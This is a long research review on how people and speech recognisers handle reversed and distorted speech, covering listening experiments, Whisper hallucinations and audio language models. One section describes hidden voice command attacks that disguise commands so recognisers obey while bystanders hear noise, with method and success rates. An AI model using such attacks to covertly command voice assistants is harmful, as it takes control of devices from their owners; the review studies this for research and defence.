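In the first experiment, Lepori and Firestone garbled 54 familiar phrases, such as "laughter is the best medicine". Participants heard each clip forwards and backwards and chose the version that contained English. Both versions had the same length, loudness and overall mix of frequencies, so participants could not use those to tell them apart. They were right 70.6% of the time, and 92.9% of them got more right than wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, accuracy was 63.8%.

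People choosing between two clips can pick the one that sounds more like speech, even if neither sounds much like it. In the second experiment, participants therefore heard one clip at a time and labelled it as speech or not. Accuracy fell to 62.2%. Participants labelled 63.0% of the forward clips as speech, but they also wrongly labelled 38.5% of the backward clips as speech.

The third experiment tested whether people understood any of the content. Participants heard a phrase without its last word, such as "It is no use crying over spilled", and chose between the right ending and the ending of another phrase, such as "milk" and "medicine". They chose correctly 67.6% of the time. Lepori and Firestone had picked the 20 phrases that people had found easiest to classify in the second experiment, so the score would probably be lower for randomly selected phrases.

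Expectation strongly affects hearing, so the two options might have helped people hear the phrase. Participants could see "medicine", think of "laughter is the best medicine", and play the clip again with that in mind. In the fourth experiment, the options appeared only after the clip had finished. Accuracy was 67.8% overall and 69.8% on the trials where participants played the clip just once. They must have picked up some of the words before they saw the options.

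Hearing one word, such as "crying", could be enough to choose "milk". The fifth experiment used sums instead, such as "six minus two", where mishearing any word would usually give the wrong answer. Participants knew to expect digits and "plus" or "minus", which left 110 possible sums. They chose the right answer 64.6% of the time. Someone who caught only "minus" could still do better than chance by picking the smaller number, so Lepori and Firestone also checked the trials where that kind of guess would be wrong, and participants scored 67.8% on those.

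Lepori and Firestone's conclusion that people "could reliably comprehend most or all of the content" of these sums is too strong. If participants either knew the answer or guessed, a score of 64.6% means that they knew it about 29% of the time and guessed the rest. That is still far more than the zero that the transcription test had suggested.

### What a failed transcription proves

Psychologists have long known about this gap. In *Subliminal Messages*, a textbook chapter with the same title as the 1985 paper, Vokey explains it with two thresholds. Below the subjective threshold, people say they are guessing. Below the objective threshold, which is lower, their answers are no better than chance. In 1884, Peirce and Jastrow judged tiny differences in pressure on their own fingertips and were right more often than chance, even when they were convinced they were guessing.

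A failure to transcribe a command therefore doesn't prove that nobody heard anything in it. Researchers would also have to show that people do no better than chance on easy questions. By this standard, whole reversal hides meaning better than Carlini and colleagues' garbling did. Students scored between 45% and 56% on Vokey and Read's two-choice questions about the content of reversed sentences, while Lepori and Firestone's participants scored between 65% and 68% on two-choice questions about garbled speech. The questions were different, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But whole reversal is much worse at hiding that someone is speaking, since almost every student could tell a man from a woman.

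However, someone who scores above chance, picking the right answer 65% of the time when forced to choose, may still feel that they heard only noise. Vokey points out that there is no convincing evidence that information below the subjective threshold does much more than improve people's guesses, and such guesses are unlikely to make many people unplug a smart speaker.

### Laboratory listeners and bystanders

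Lepori and Firestone suggest that people "may well know that they're being attacked" by such commands. But their participants knew that a robot had hidden English messages in the audio, had nothing else to do but listen, and could replay the clips, except in the single-play trials. A bystander hears a command once, without warning, while cooking or talking to someone.

These tests are therefore more informative when people fail to understand the speech. If attentive students in a quiet room cannot understand a reversed sentence, a distracted person in a kitchen almost certainly can't either, but that person may also completely miss a garbled command that attentive participants partly understand. Lepori and Firestone also note that their results do not cover every kind of attack. People cannot hear ultrasonic commands, and commands hidden in recordings of normal speech seem particularly difficult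 to make out.

In a 1953 experiment described by Pellegrino and colleagues, Colin Cherry had people concentrate on speech in one ear while he played reversed speech in the other. Most of them later said that the reversed speech had sounded like normal speech, and only a few had noticed anything "queer about it". A person who is busy with something else might likewise mistake a reversed command for ordinary speech, such as the sound of a radio.

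## Controlled tests of speech recognisers on reversed and distorted speech

Researchers can run a speech recogniser on thousands of recordings distorted in dozens of ways, whereas a listening test can cover only a few distortions because people get tired and remember sentences they have already heard. In *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022) tested four recognisers this way to find out whether they fail on the same distorted speech as people.

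The recognisers were DeepSpeech, Fairseq-S2T and Silero, which work from spectrograms or similar features, and wav2vec 2.0, which works from the raw waveform. All four were trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, but not on the distortions. On new, undistorted recordings from the same collection, they transcribed about 80% of the words correctly.

Adolfi and colleagues took all their human data from earlier listening experiments. They used curves showing how people's understanding changes as a distortion gets stronger, and looked for the same shapes in the recognisers' results. They compared the curves by eye, which can show that two curves rise and fall together but not that a recogniser and a person get the same number of words right.

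| Distortion | What it does | People | Recognisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | Puts the measurements in each short segment in random order | Understanding falls steeply as segments get longer | Same pattern, with speech unrecognisable at about 2 ms |
| Local reversal | Reverses each segment in place | No loss from 5 to 50 ms, and some understanding beyond 100 ms | Follow the human curve closely |
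| Time warping | Speeds speech up or slows it down without changing the pitch | Cope up to a factor of 3 or 4, but speeding up does more harm | Same pattern |
| Mosaic | Averages the sound within blocks of time and frequency, like pixelating a picture | Easier than local reversal | Same pattern |
| Interruption | Replaces some segments with noise or silence | Worst when the segments are fairly short, nearly normal when they are somewhat longer | Differ from one another, with wav2vec 2.0 most like people |
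| Repackaging | Speeds up each segment and adds silence after it | The silence restores much of the lost understanding | The silence adds errors |

Shuffling ruins speech at 2 milliseconds, while reversal does little harm at 50, which fits the derivation from signal theory.

That derivation gave no reason to expect the same tolerance from wav2vec 2.0, which has access to the sound's phase, but Adolfi and colleagues do not report it as an exception. Apparently, a model that takes the raw waveform as input can learn from ordinary speech to ignore whether short segments are reversed. Gemma 4 12B may have learned this too, although its design is very different.

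The longest segments in the reversal test were 1.2 seconds, so most sentences were never reversed whole. In a related test, Adolfi and colleagues reversed only the rise and fall of loudness within each frequency band, which did less damage than reversing the waveform. Even then, the recognisers could make out almost nothing once the segments were longer than about 100 milliseconds, so none of the four recognisers is likely to be able to transcribe a wholly reversed command.

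Similar curves don't prove that recognisers process speech as people do. Adolfi and colleagues point out that if the useful information in speech is concentrated at certain timescales, any system that depends on it will fail when a distortion destroys the information at those timescales. The similarity still matters for disguised commands, because an attacker wants speech that a recogniser can transcribe but people can't understand, and local reversal produced no obvious range of segment lengths at which this happened.

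### Speech that people follow and recognisers do not

Repackaging, which means cutting sped-up speech into short pieces and putting silence between them, produced the clearest difference between people and recognisers. In the listening experiments, people found speech played at nearly three times its normal speed hard to understand. With repackaging, their understanding improved greatly as the total length approached that of the original recording, then got worse again when researchers added more silence. The silence contains no information about the words, so it must help people use the information already in the speech.

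The recognisers made more errors with every increase in silence, and did not improve at the point where the silence made up for the extra speed. Adolfi and colleagues also tried several speeds and segment lengths, but found no such improvement at any of them.

One explanation for the human result is that brain rhythms divide speech into pieces of roughly fixed duration, and the silence gives each piece enough time. Another is that the silence puts the sharp rises in loudness back where listeners expect them. Adolfi and colleagues argue that recognisers lack any such mechanism and different training or larger models would not solve the problem.

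The study did not test this, because it trained no recogniser on repackaged speech. All four recognisers were trained on recordings of people reading books aloud, which rarely contain such regular gaps, so a lack of training could also explain the failure. The comparison did not include Whisper, which was trained on far more varied recordings.

### Training on locally reversed speech

Ng and Lee did train recognisers on distorted speech, but they first tested recognisers trained only on natural speech. They used four collections of recordings, three in English and one in Mandarin. The peak in errors at 5-millisecond segments appeared in all four. Errors then fell as the segments grew to 20 milliseconds, and rose again up to 50. The human curve that Adolfi and colleagues used shows perfect understanding throughout that range.

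Ng and Lee suggest that noise from the joins between segments may cause the peak. Adolfi and colleagues smoothed their joins and found that this did not change their results, which is some evidence against this explanation. But they used different recognisers and did not discuss 5-millisecond segments separately.

The recognisers made some mistakes that they rarely make on natural speech, such as mistaking "m" for "n" or "w" for "l". They also added or dropped small words such as "a" and "the" more often. In Mandarin, segments of 10 milliseconds or less led to more confusion between characters that differ by one sound or tone, while longer segments led to more missing characters. Losing "the" would not change a command to turn on the kitchen light, but confusing two similar room names would.

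Ng and Lee then trained new recognisers on the natural recordings plus two reversed copies, made with neighbouring segment lengths such as 15 and 20 milliseconds. On recordings of people reading the *Wall Street Journal*, the word error rate fell from 14.5% to between 9.9% and 11.1%, depending on the segment lengths. When the recognisers also used a separate language model, the error rate fell only from 4.5% to 4.3% at best. Training on sped-up and slowed-down copies instead gave error rates of 9.7% without the language model and 3.9% with it. The reversed copies probably helped mainly by adding variety to the training data.

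All these figures are for natural speech. Ng and Lee did not test whether the new recognisers transcribe reversed speech any better, and they never reversed segments longer than 50 milliseconds.

### Hidden commands in 2019

Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, tried to make speech that recognisers could understand but people couldn't. They reasoned that a recogniser discards much of a sound before it identifies words, so different sounds, such as a frame of audio and its reversal, can produce nearly the same features. Some of the sounds that share a command's features might seem like noise to a person.

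Their attacker knows how recognisers usually process sound but nothing about the particular model (a black-box setting). The attacker has taken control of a loudspeaker near the victim's voice assistant. The victim may hear the sound but is not expecting a command and, if the attack works, does not recognise one.

Abdullah and colleagues tested ten speech recognisers and two systems that identify people by voice. Seven of the twelve were commercial services, including ones from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They report a 100% success rate for every phrase, which means only that they found at least one distorted version that worked on each system. When they made 20 versions of each of four commands, about 80% worked. One recogniser could not recognise the commands even before they were distorted, so they tested it on phrases from its training data, which is an easier test.

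Those tests used sound files. For seven of the recognisers, Abdullah and colleagues also played recordings through a loudspeaker to a microphone one foot away. Six recognisers got four recordings each and transcribed 20 of the 24 perfectly. The seventh, Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, transcribed all 15 of its recordings. One of the six, Kaldi-DNN, failed on every recording at first and succeeded only with less distorted ones. Abdullah and colleagues suspect it was trained on too little noisy speech. If they are right, the attack depends on the model more than their argument about shared features implies.

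The evidence about human listeners is much weaker. Abdullah and colleagues infer from earlier hearing research that people perceive irregular, discontinuous sounds as noise. They mention "manual listening tests" that identified the most distorted recordings, but they don't describe recruiting any listeners in their experimental setup. The inference is also doubtful, because locally reversed speech is full of discontinuities and people understand it well at many segment lengths. In Lepori and Firestone's later work on a different kind of garbled command, people understood more than a transcription test had suggested, which is another reason for caution. Abdullah and colleagues therefore showed that recognisers could transcribe their recordings, but not that a bystander would fail to notice a command.

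The success rates also come from tests on 2019 services. Whisper discards phase too, so the general idea still applies to its front end. But Kaldi-DNN's initial failure shows that a model can use the usual features and still fail to transcribe a distorted command, so the old rates can't replace a test of current models.

### Speed and timing

Another way to disguise a command is to play it very fast. In the time-warping test, both people and recognisers got worse as speech got faster. Kawamura (2025), in *AI-Guided Learning*, used this kind of similarity to build a system that varies a recording's playback speed from one speech sound to the next. The system relies on the hypothesis that a recogniser's confidence is higher for passages that people find easier to hear. On average, it played recordings about 1.3 times faster than normal. In a blind test, 50 people rated these recordings higher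 than ones played at that average speed throughout.

Listeners' ratings of clarity are a poor guide to how well they understand speech, according to *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (Tuttösí, Lim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 56 French speakers on computer-generated sentences containing English words from pairs such as "peel" and "pill", where the vowel in "peel" is usually longer. In sentences with one such word, slowing the speech only around words like "peel" cut errors on those words from 60.2% to 29.5%. Slowing whole sentences helped less with words like "peel" and raised errors on words like "pill" from 16.9% to 29.7%. Yet listeners gave higher clarity ratings to versions that also slowed the "pill" words.

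Tuttösí and colleagues then ran Whisper on the same sentences and 41 more. It got 21.4% of the target words wrong at the original speed and 16.4% when the whole sentence was slower. Slowing only the speech around words like "peel", which had helped the French speakers most, made almost no difference. With all three ways of slowing the speech, Whisper also more often wrote a third word, such as "peak" for "peel", instead of confusing the two words in the pair.

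They conclude that Whisper does not use duration as humans do, but that comparison was with French speakers listening to a second language. In another of their experiments, native English speakers largely ignored the timing of clear speech and began to rely on it only when the sound was poor. Whisper's lack of response to targeted slowing in clear speech may therefore be normal for a fluent listener. Its improvement when everything was slower was also only just statistically significant, and only in sentences with a single target word. The failure on repackaged speech is much stronger evidence that recognisers handle timing differently from people.

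### Whisper on whistles and noise

Psychologists have long used two more severe distortions. Sine-wave speech replaces the voice with a few whistles that follow its strongest frequencies. Noise-vocoded speech, like a cochlear implant, keeps the rise and fall of loudness in each of several frequency bands, but it replaces the sound within each band with noise. Using more bands preserves more detail of the speech.

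Alavilli, Banerjee and colleagues tested one of the smaller Whisper models on 795 sine-wave clips and 1,000 noise-vocoded clips in *Incorporating Talker Identity Aids With Improving Speech Recognition in Adversarial Environments* (2024). Whisper's character error rate reached almost 200% when the vocoded speech had only one or four bands. The paper cites people's ability to understand such speech, but the researchers played none of their clips to listeners. People would probably struggle with single-band speech too, because it preserves little except the sentence's changing loudness.

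An error rate of 2 is much worse than hearing nothing. The rate is

$$\text{character error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where S is the number of wrong characters, D the number missing, I the number added, and N the number in the correct transcript. A blank page has D = N and nothing else, so it scores exactly 1. A score of 2 requires S + D + I = 2N. Each correct character can be wrong or missing only once, so S + D is at most N, and I must be at least N. Whisper was therefore adding roughly as many characters as the sentence contained, or more.

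Alavilli and colleagues also built a model that combines Whisper's internal representations with information about the speaker's voice. Its error rate on the same clips stayed below 1, which they credit to the voice information. But the model also writes single letters instead of longer pieces of text, and Whisper improved in heavy noise when they changed it to do the same without the voice information. Some of the gain may come from the model adding less text of its own.

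### Transcripts of words that nobody spoke

Hallucinated transcripts can mislead any test of reversed speech. Researchers have mostly studied them with recordings that contain no speech, where almost any text must be wrong. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues collected over 300,000 clips of everyday sounds, artificial noise and silence for *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). Aparin, Popov and colleagues used about 27,000 clips of city noise and other sounds in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). Zolkepli tested silence, music and other sounds separately in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026). All three studies tested Whisper large-v3, but their results were very different.

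| Study | Recordings | What counted as a hallucination | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 clips of sounds, noise and silence | Text with letters or numbers | 40.3% |
| Aparin and colleagues | 26,963 clips, mostly everyday sounds | A clip that passed Whisper's own filter for non-speech | 86.88% |
| Zolkepli | 42 near-silent clips | Words | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | The same 42 clips | Any output, even a full stop | 100% |
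| Zolkepli | 1,168 clips of non-speech sounds | Words | 89.9% |

Aparin and colleagues arrived at the figure of 86.88% by counting every clip whose text Whisper's filter did not suppress as a hallucination, without checking the text for words. The filter suppresses text only when Whisper's estimated probability that the clip contains no speech is high and its average confidence in the text is low. About 4% of the clips had labels for speech, music or human sounds, so a few of the transcripts may have been partly right, but leaving such clips out hardly changed the rate for that part of the collection.

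Aparin and colleagues reduced the rate to 27.33% by changing Whisper's internal activations while it processed a clip. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents those activations as a combination of a few features out of thousands. They identified the ten features that best predicted whether Whisper would hallucinate, shifted them away from the values associated with hallucination, and converted the changed features back into activations. A simpler method, which adds one fixed adjustment to the activations, reduced the rate only to 82.37%.

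The improvement came with less accurate recognition of real speech. The word error rate on clear English recordings rose from 2.11% to 3.70%, and the character error rate on one set of Chinese recordings rose from 9.29% to 59.92%. Aparin and colleagues attribute part of the loss of accuracy in Chinese to the autoencoder, which was not trained on Chinese speech.

Barański and colleagues found that "thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of Whisper's hallucinations, probably because Whisper learned from the subtitles of online videos. Few testers would mistake either phrase for a correct transcription of a reversed command. But about a third of the hallucinations were texts that appeared only once in the experiment, and a list of stock phrases would miss those.

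The length of a recording also affects what Whisper transcribes. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 sounds to different lengths, Whisper produced text for 52.1% of them at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds and 62.3% at thirty. The same sound often led to different text at different lengths. If trimming a reversed recording changes its transcript, the new text may therefore be just another hallucination.

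Software that detects speech and removes everything else is a good remedy for hallucinations in ordinary recordings. Barański and colleagues added non-speech sounds before and after normal speech, which gave Whisper a word error rate of 104.8%, and a good speech detector reduced it to 8.0%. Speech detection is unlikely to solve the problem for reversed speech, because a reversed recording still contains a voice. Whisper can invent words for any voice the detector lets through, and if the detector removes the voice, the test no longer measures Whisper's response to reversed speech. None of the three studies used reversed speech, so how often Whisper hallucinates on it is unknown.

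A speech recogniser that hallucinates less can also miss more real speech. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper trained for Malay with many non-speech clips. It wrote words for only 16.7% of the silent recordings, but it also recovered just 41.1% of phrases spoken by people or synthetic voices, against 69.8% for large-v3, and wrote nothing for 58.0% of clips with repeated speech. If such a model returned a blank for a reversed command, it might have failed to decode the words or learned to leave out unusual speech.

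To keep Whisper from hallucinating speech, Zolkepli trained it on non-speech clips and on recordings of a synthetic voice saying the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. His best version wrote words for 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. It still produced words for 47.8% of a set of real recordings with no voice in them, down from 99.9%.

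## What tests of audio language models imply about reversed commands

Nobody appears to have published a test of how many wholly reversed commands current audio language models recognise. Researchers have tested speech encoders on reversed speech, but for other purposes. *Evaluating Speaker Identity Coding in Self-supervised Models and Humans* reversed recordings to disrupt the speech sounds. The researchers trained a simple classifier to identify speakers from forward recordings, then tested it on both forward and reversed ones. This measures how well speakers can be identified after reversal, but not whether their words can still be recognised.

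*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) tested video models on playback direction with 1,300 pairs of clips, one forwards and one reversed, including scenes of pouring and melting. The researchers removed the soundtracks because the sound might have given the direction away. There seems to be no equivalent test for sound alone, so the evidence on reversed commands is mostly indirect.

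### The nearest thing to a direct test

The one study that did include some reversed speech is by Noever and McKee (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox*. They made 131 audio puzzles that they expected people to solve and machines to fail, such as overlapping voices, speech in heavy noise, and stretched or spliced words. The best of the seven systems, an audio version of GPT-4, solved nine of them (6.9%). Three small versions of Whisper solved six, two and one. (The abstract mentions 917 challenges, but that is the 131 puzzles multiplied by the seven systems.)

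Noever and McKee write that AI transcriptions "failed almost entirely" on reversed speech and on spatial audio, such as speech with heavy echo. They give no separate score for reversed speech. They put the two in one category when describing the puzzles, yet "spatial speech" scored highest of all the categories, at 25%. Either they counted the reversed clips in another category or the failure was less complete than they suggest.

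The human comparison is also unclear. Nine volunteers averaged 52%, but the paper elsewhere calls human performance "near-perfect". It says people could, with effort, identify some backward words in short clips. Vokey and Read's students barely beat chance when they tried to pick out a word from a reversed sentence, so understanding fully reversed speech doesn't really belong among the tasks people find easy.

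Noever and McKee found that telling a speech recogniser what kind of puzzle to expect, or letting it make several guesses, hardly helped. Separating overlapping voices before transcription significantly improved accuracy on those puzzles. They conclude that the problem was in processing the sound rather than in reasoning about it. If that also applies to reversed speech, telling a model that a recording is backwards may help little, but reversing the recording before giving it to the model should solve the problem.

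A later study, *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), tested a different distortion, whistle-like sine-wave speech, as a way to keep bots out of websites. Three audio language models and two of OpenAI's transcription models did well on most of seven existing audio CAPTCHAs, with success rates near 100% on some. All five scored 0% on the sine-wave version, although the paper describes the speech as intelligible to people.

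This fits the idea that models recognise only speech that resembles their training data. But it is weak evidence about reversal, because sine-wave speech removes most of the detail in each frame without changing the frames' order, while reversal changes the order and keeps the detail. The three audio language models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026, as were the systems that Noever and McKee tested.

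### Which sound came first?

A model might decode a reversed command by recognising pieces of it and reversing their order. Several studies have tested whether audio language models can tell the order of sounds, though mostly with sounds such as footsteps rather than words.

Kulkarni, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Failure Modes in Temporal Understanding*, wrote 1,657 multiple-choice questions about which of four sounds starts first, ends last or lasts longest. The right answer always won by at least a second. They asked each question with the recording, with silence instead, with only a short written caption of the recording, and with both the recording and the caption. These are the results for which sound starts first, where guessing would score 25%:

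| Model | Silence | Recording | Caption only | Recording and caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 30.9% | 30.9% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| Kimi-Audio | 22.0% | 58.0% | 61.4% | 68.8% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 25.6% | 60.4% | 71.6% | 67.2% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 24.4% | 50.4% | 68.9% | 62.7% |

Three of the four models clearly used the recording. Qwen2-Audio scored the same with the recording as with silence, to two decimal places, on all three kinds of question, and adding the recording to the caption didn't change its scores either. A model that processed audio poorly would still change a few answers, so the recordings may never have reached Qwen2-Audio. Its scores shouldn't count as evidence about hearing.

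The other three models' scores may overstate how well they judge order. When a clip contained too few sounds, Kulkarni and colleagues filled the remaining answer options with sounds that weren't in it, and a model can rule those out without knowing which sound came first. This could also help explain why a caption alone works so well.

Some information about order seems to reach the models without affecting their answers. Kulkarni and colleagues changed how Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio distributed attention across the recording at a single layer. Average accuracy rose from 55.9% to 59.1% without further training. Changing which parts of the audio the models attended to corrected more mistakes than increasing their attention to the audio as a whole.

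Primus and Widmer (2026), in *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models*, looked for the place where models store this information. They made pairs of ten-second clips with the same two sounds in opposite orders and asked three newer models, AF-Next, MOSS-Audio and Qwen3-Omni, whether one sound came before or after the other. While a model processed the first clip, they replaced some of its internal activations with those from the second. They measured the effect as

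$$S = \frac{p_x - p_{\tilde{x}}}{p_x - p_y}$$

Here p_x is the probability the model assigns to the right answer for the first clip, p_y is the probability it assigns to the same answer for the second clip, and p_x̃ is the probability it assigns to that answer for the first clip after the swap. Suppose a model gives "before" a probability of 0.9 for the first clip and 0.1 for the second, and the swap lowers the 0.9 to 0.3. Then S = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so the swap has three quarters of the effect of playing the other clip.

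In the early layers, swapping the audio's activations had a strong effect. In the middle layers, most of the effect came instead from swapping the activations at the words in the question that name the sounds. If the question mentions a dog, the model's activations at the word "dog" come to include roughly when the barking occurred in the clip. Primus and Widmer then shifted those activations towards "early" or "late" while the models processed real recordings. This reversed between 71% and 84% of the answers that had disagreed with the direction of the shift, so the models use this information to answer.

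The activations store a sound's position only roughly. When Primus and Widmer tried to read it from the activations in 30-second clips, their estimates were off by 3.5 to 4 seconds on average, compared with about 7 seconds for always guessing the middle of the clip. The activations also matched a sound's relative position in the recording better than its time in seconds. If the error shrinks in proportion to the clip's length, it would be about a quarter of a second in a two-second command. That might be precise enough to tell the first word from the last, but not to order the sounds within a word.

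Models also do badly when asked for exact times. In *Not in Sync*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked four models when events started in recordings of everyday sounds, talks and music. In the first tests, the answers were about five to seven seconds too early on average. But in later tests with controlled clip lengths, they were often too late in short clips and too early in long ones. The average error, ignoring direction, ranged from 0.6 to 2.5 seconds in five-second clips and from 23 to 31 seconds in two-minute clips. An ordinary sound detector was off by 0.2 and 2.9 seconds, respectively.

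Qwen2-Audio made the largest of those errors. It processes only 30 seconds of audio (Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues, 2026, *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*), so it may never have received most of a two-minute clip. The five-second results are more relevant to commands anyway.

None of this shows that a model would fail on reversed speech. In one example from Yao and colleagues, a model summarised a talk correctly but placed a remark at 9 seconds when it came at 13. Transcribing a talk requires getting the order of much shorter sounds right, so models must handle that order separately from the rough timing they use to answer questions. However, they learned this skill from forward speech, and reversal disrupts the order they learned. Poor timing mainly makes it less likely that a model could work out a reversed command step by step, by listing the sounds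 and rearranging them.

### Right answers without listening

If a model correctly identifies a reversed command as being about a kitchen light, it may have decoded the words or guessed from the question.

Guessing can raise scores a lot. *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared audio language models' scores before and after the extra training that developers give them to improve their answers, using both real recordings and silence of the same length. On MMAU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark of speech, music and other sounds, the most effective training method raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy from 45.2% to 60.0% with the recordings. With silence, accuracy rose by 11.2 points, about three quarters as much.

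Chen and colleagues also replaced the recordings with silence during training. Qwen2-Audio still improved by 7.6 points on the real benchmark. Models released by other groups showed the same pattern. One of them, AudioMCQ, gained 5.0 points with the recordings and 6.4 with silence.

The training partly taught the models how to take a multiple-choice test. Qwen2-Audio gave an answer that was not among the options for 17.2% of the MMAU questions before the training and 7.6% after it. When Chen and colleagues removed the options and asked the model to answer in its own words, most of the gains disappeared.

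These figures measure improvement, though, and a model can improve by guessing better while still relying on the sound for many of its answers. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026), a model answered 1,000 MMAU questions once from the recordings and once from captions it had written. It scored 7.6 points higher overall with the recordings, and 11.1 points higher on the questions about non-speech sounds. So the model got information from the recordings that it hadn't put in its captions. Reversed commands would be harder, because the recording may contain little that the model can use.

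When a recording doesn't contain the answer to a question, models often give one anyway. Nesterenko and colleagues used recordings of 40 people reading aloud passages from a reading test, and asked Qwen2-Audio 235 questions that the passages did not answer. It answered 94.0% of them. When the prompt allowed it to say that it didn't know, it still answered 69.8%. Given the same option, a cascade of Whisper and a text-only model answered 67.7%.

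Repeating the question wouldn't expose these invented answers. When Nesterenko and colleagues sampled ten responses to each question, Qwen2-Audio's responses all got the same verdict for 92% of the unanswerable questions, usually because it made up the same answer every time. So if a tester plays a reversed command ten times and gets "kitchen light" each time, that consistency doesn't prove the model recognised the command.

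Results can also depend on whether the voice is synthetic or human. Nesterenko and colleagues first used synthetic voices, and the cascade looked far better than Qwen2-Audio at abstaining when it couldn't answer. They then asked 126 unanswerable questions about the same passages in both synthetic and human voices. When allowed to abstain, the cascade still answered 11.1% of them for synthetic voices and 65.9% for human ones. Qwen2-Audio answered 78.6% and 72.2%, which is not a significant difference. Whisper makes more mistakes on human readers, which leaves the text model with a faulty transcript. Synthetic voices make it easy to produce hundreds of reversed commands, but the results might not hold for recordings of people.

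Noise-like or unintelligible recordings cause the same problem for audio language models as for Whisper. In *HalluAudio* (2026), many models produced fluent, specific transcripts of a clip with no intelligible speech, though the output of some models expressed uncertainty.

A model could also fail to recognise the words but notice that the recording was strange. *VocalGrad* (2026) suggests that models notice changes in sound less reliably than one might expect. It tests them with two-choice questions about changes such as a different pitch or added background noise. To check whether the words were a distraction, the researchers repeated the test for four kinds of change with pure tones, using 240 samples of each. Several models improved, but none scored above 70% on any of the four, where guessing would score 50%. However, pure tones are an unusual input for models that learned mostly from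 real recordings. Playing speech backwards also changes the sound much more than a shift in pitch does, so a model that fails this test might well pass a test of playback direction.

### Finding the words inside the model

A model's output is a poor guide to which words it has recognised, because the output may be a fabricated answer or a refusal. Another way to test recognition is to look for the words in the model's internal activations.

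In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) studied how models process ordinary forward speech. The models had about three billion parameters and had learned to continue sentences that switch between spoken and written words. Although they were never trained to transcribe speech, the written form of a spoken word often appeared in their middle layers as they processed it.

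Sternberg and colleagues found the words in three ways. The first, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, which shows what the model would write if it stopped there. The second compares the model's activations for a spoken word with its activations for written words. The third, a linear probe, is a simple classifier trained to identify words from the activations. They tested short factual sentences in a synthetic voice and counted a word as recovered if it was among the top ten candidates at any layer and at any point while it was being spoken.

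In the main model, the logit lens recovered about 62% of the words, the comparison 69% and the probe over 80%. The criterion is generous, but other words of similar frequency turned up far less often. The results also held for natural recordings, where the logit lens recovered 71.7%.

The effect depended strongly on training. When Sternberg and colleagues trained a similar model on speech and text but never mixed the two within a sentence, the logit lens recovered only 3.75% of the words. Their models also take discrete speech tokens as input, unlike most of the assistants people use. But Billa found that transcripts emerge inside Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, which suggests that something similar happens more widely.

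This suggests a way to test whether a model can decode reversed words. If it can decode a reversed "kitchen", the written word should show up in its middle layers, even if the model replies that it heard a foreign language. If no trace of the word appears there, a correct answer about the kitchen was probably a guess.

However, Sternberg and colleagues also found words that nobody had said, such as "London" after "The capital of the United Kingdom is", because the models were predicting what came next. A model that recognised only "light" in a reversed command could also predict "kitchen", so researchers would need to check whether equally likely words, such as "bedroom", appear just as often.

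The result could also depend on the method. A probe trained on forward speech and tested on reversed speech would show whether the model represents "kitchen" the same way in both directions. A probe trained on reversed speech could succeed even if the model doesn't use the information, because the probe itself might have learned to decode it. The logit lens avoids that problem because it uses only the model's own output step, but it could miss a word that the model stores in another form.

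The same kind of test might find a concept like "reversed" inside a model that hears a reversed command but doesn't mention the reversal. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, a sarcastic voice led to the concept "frustration" inside the model, although neither the prompt nor the model's caption mentioned frustration.

A model's activations can also help predict whether it will guess. Nesterenko and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen2-Audio's activations just before the model began to reply, to predict which unanswerable questions it would answer anyway. The probe scored 0.773, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A method that looked for disagreement among the ten sampled answers scored 0.506. The probe result is promising but uncertain, because it was the best of 16 versions and the model tended to avoid a wrong answer on only 25 of the 235 questions.

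All of these methods need access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't use them on closed commercial assistants.

### Reversing the file with a tool

A model that can run code can handle a reversed command much more easily by reversing the audio file and sending the result to a speech recogniser than by recognising the reversed speech directly. These are different abilities, but the difference may not matter much to someone worried about what an assistant might do, because the assistant gets the words either way.

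Several research systems already come close to this. In *Thinking with Sound* (2025), a model can, without extra training, either write its next reasoning step or change the sound and continue with the changed version. *Audio-Mind* (2026) separates tools that report something about a recording, such as its transcript or pitch, from tools that change the recording, such as those for trimming, filtering or removing noise. Reversal would fit easily into either system, but there seems to be no published case of a model that flagged a clip as possibly backwards, reversed it and then transcribed it.

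The code for reversing a clip is trivial, so the hard part is recognising that the clip needs it. Unless the user says the clip is backwards, the system has to detect this itself, and some designs make that harder. The reasoning model in *AudioToolAgent* (2025) receives only its tools' reports, never the sound itself. *AudioGenie-Reasoner*, described in *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026), starts from a rough transcript and then fills in what is missing. If the first transcript of a reversed command is fluent but made up, neither system has an obvious cue that the clip is reversed.

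AudioToolAgent might detect a problem with a reversed command, because it can consult several recognisers and audio models and has instructions to investigate when their answers conflict. Recognisers that invent text for the same reversed command might well invent different text. This would at least show that the recording was unclear, but the system would still have to work out that the recording needed reversing.

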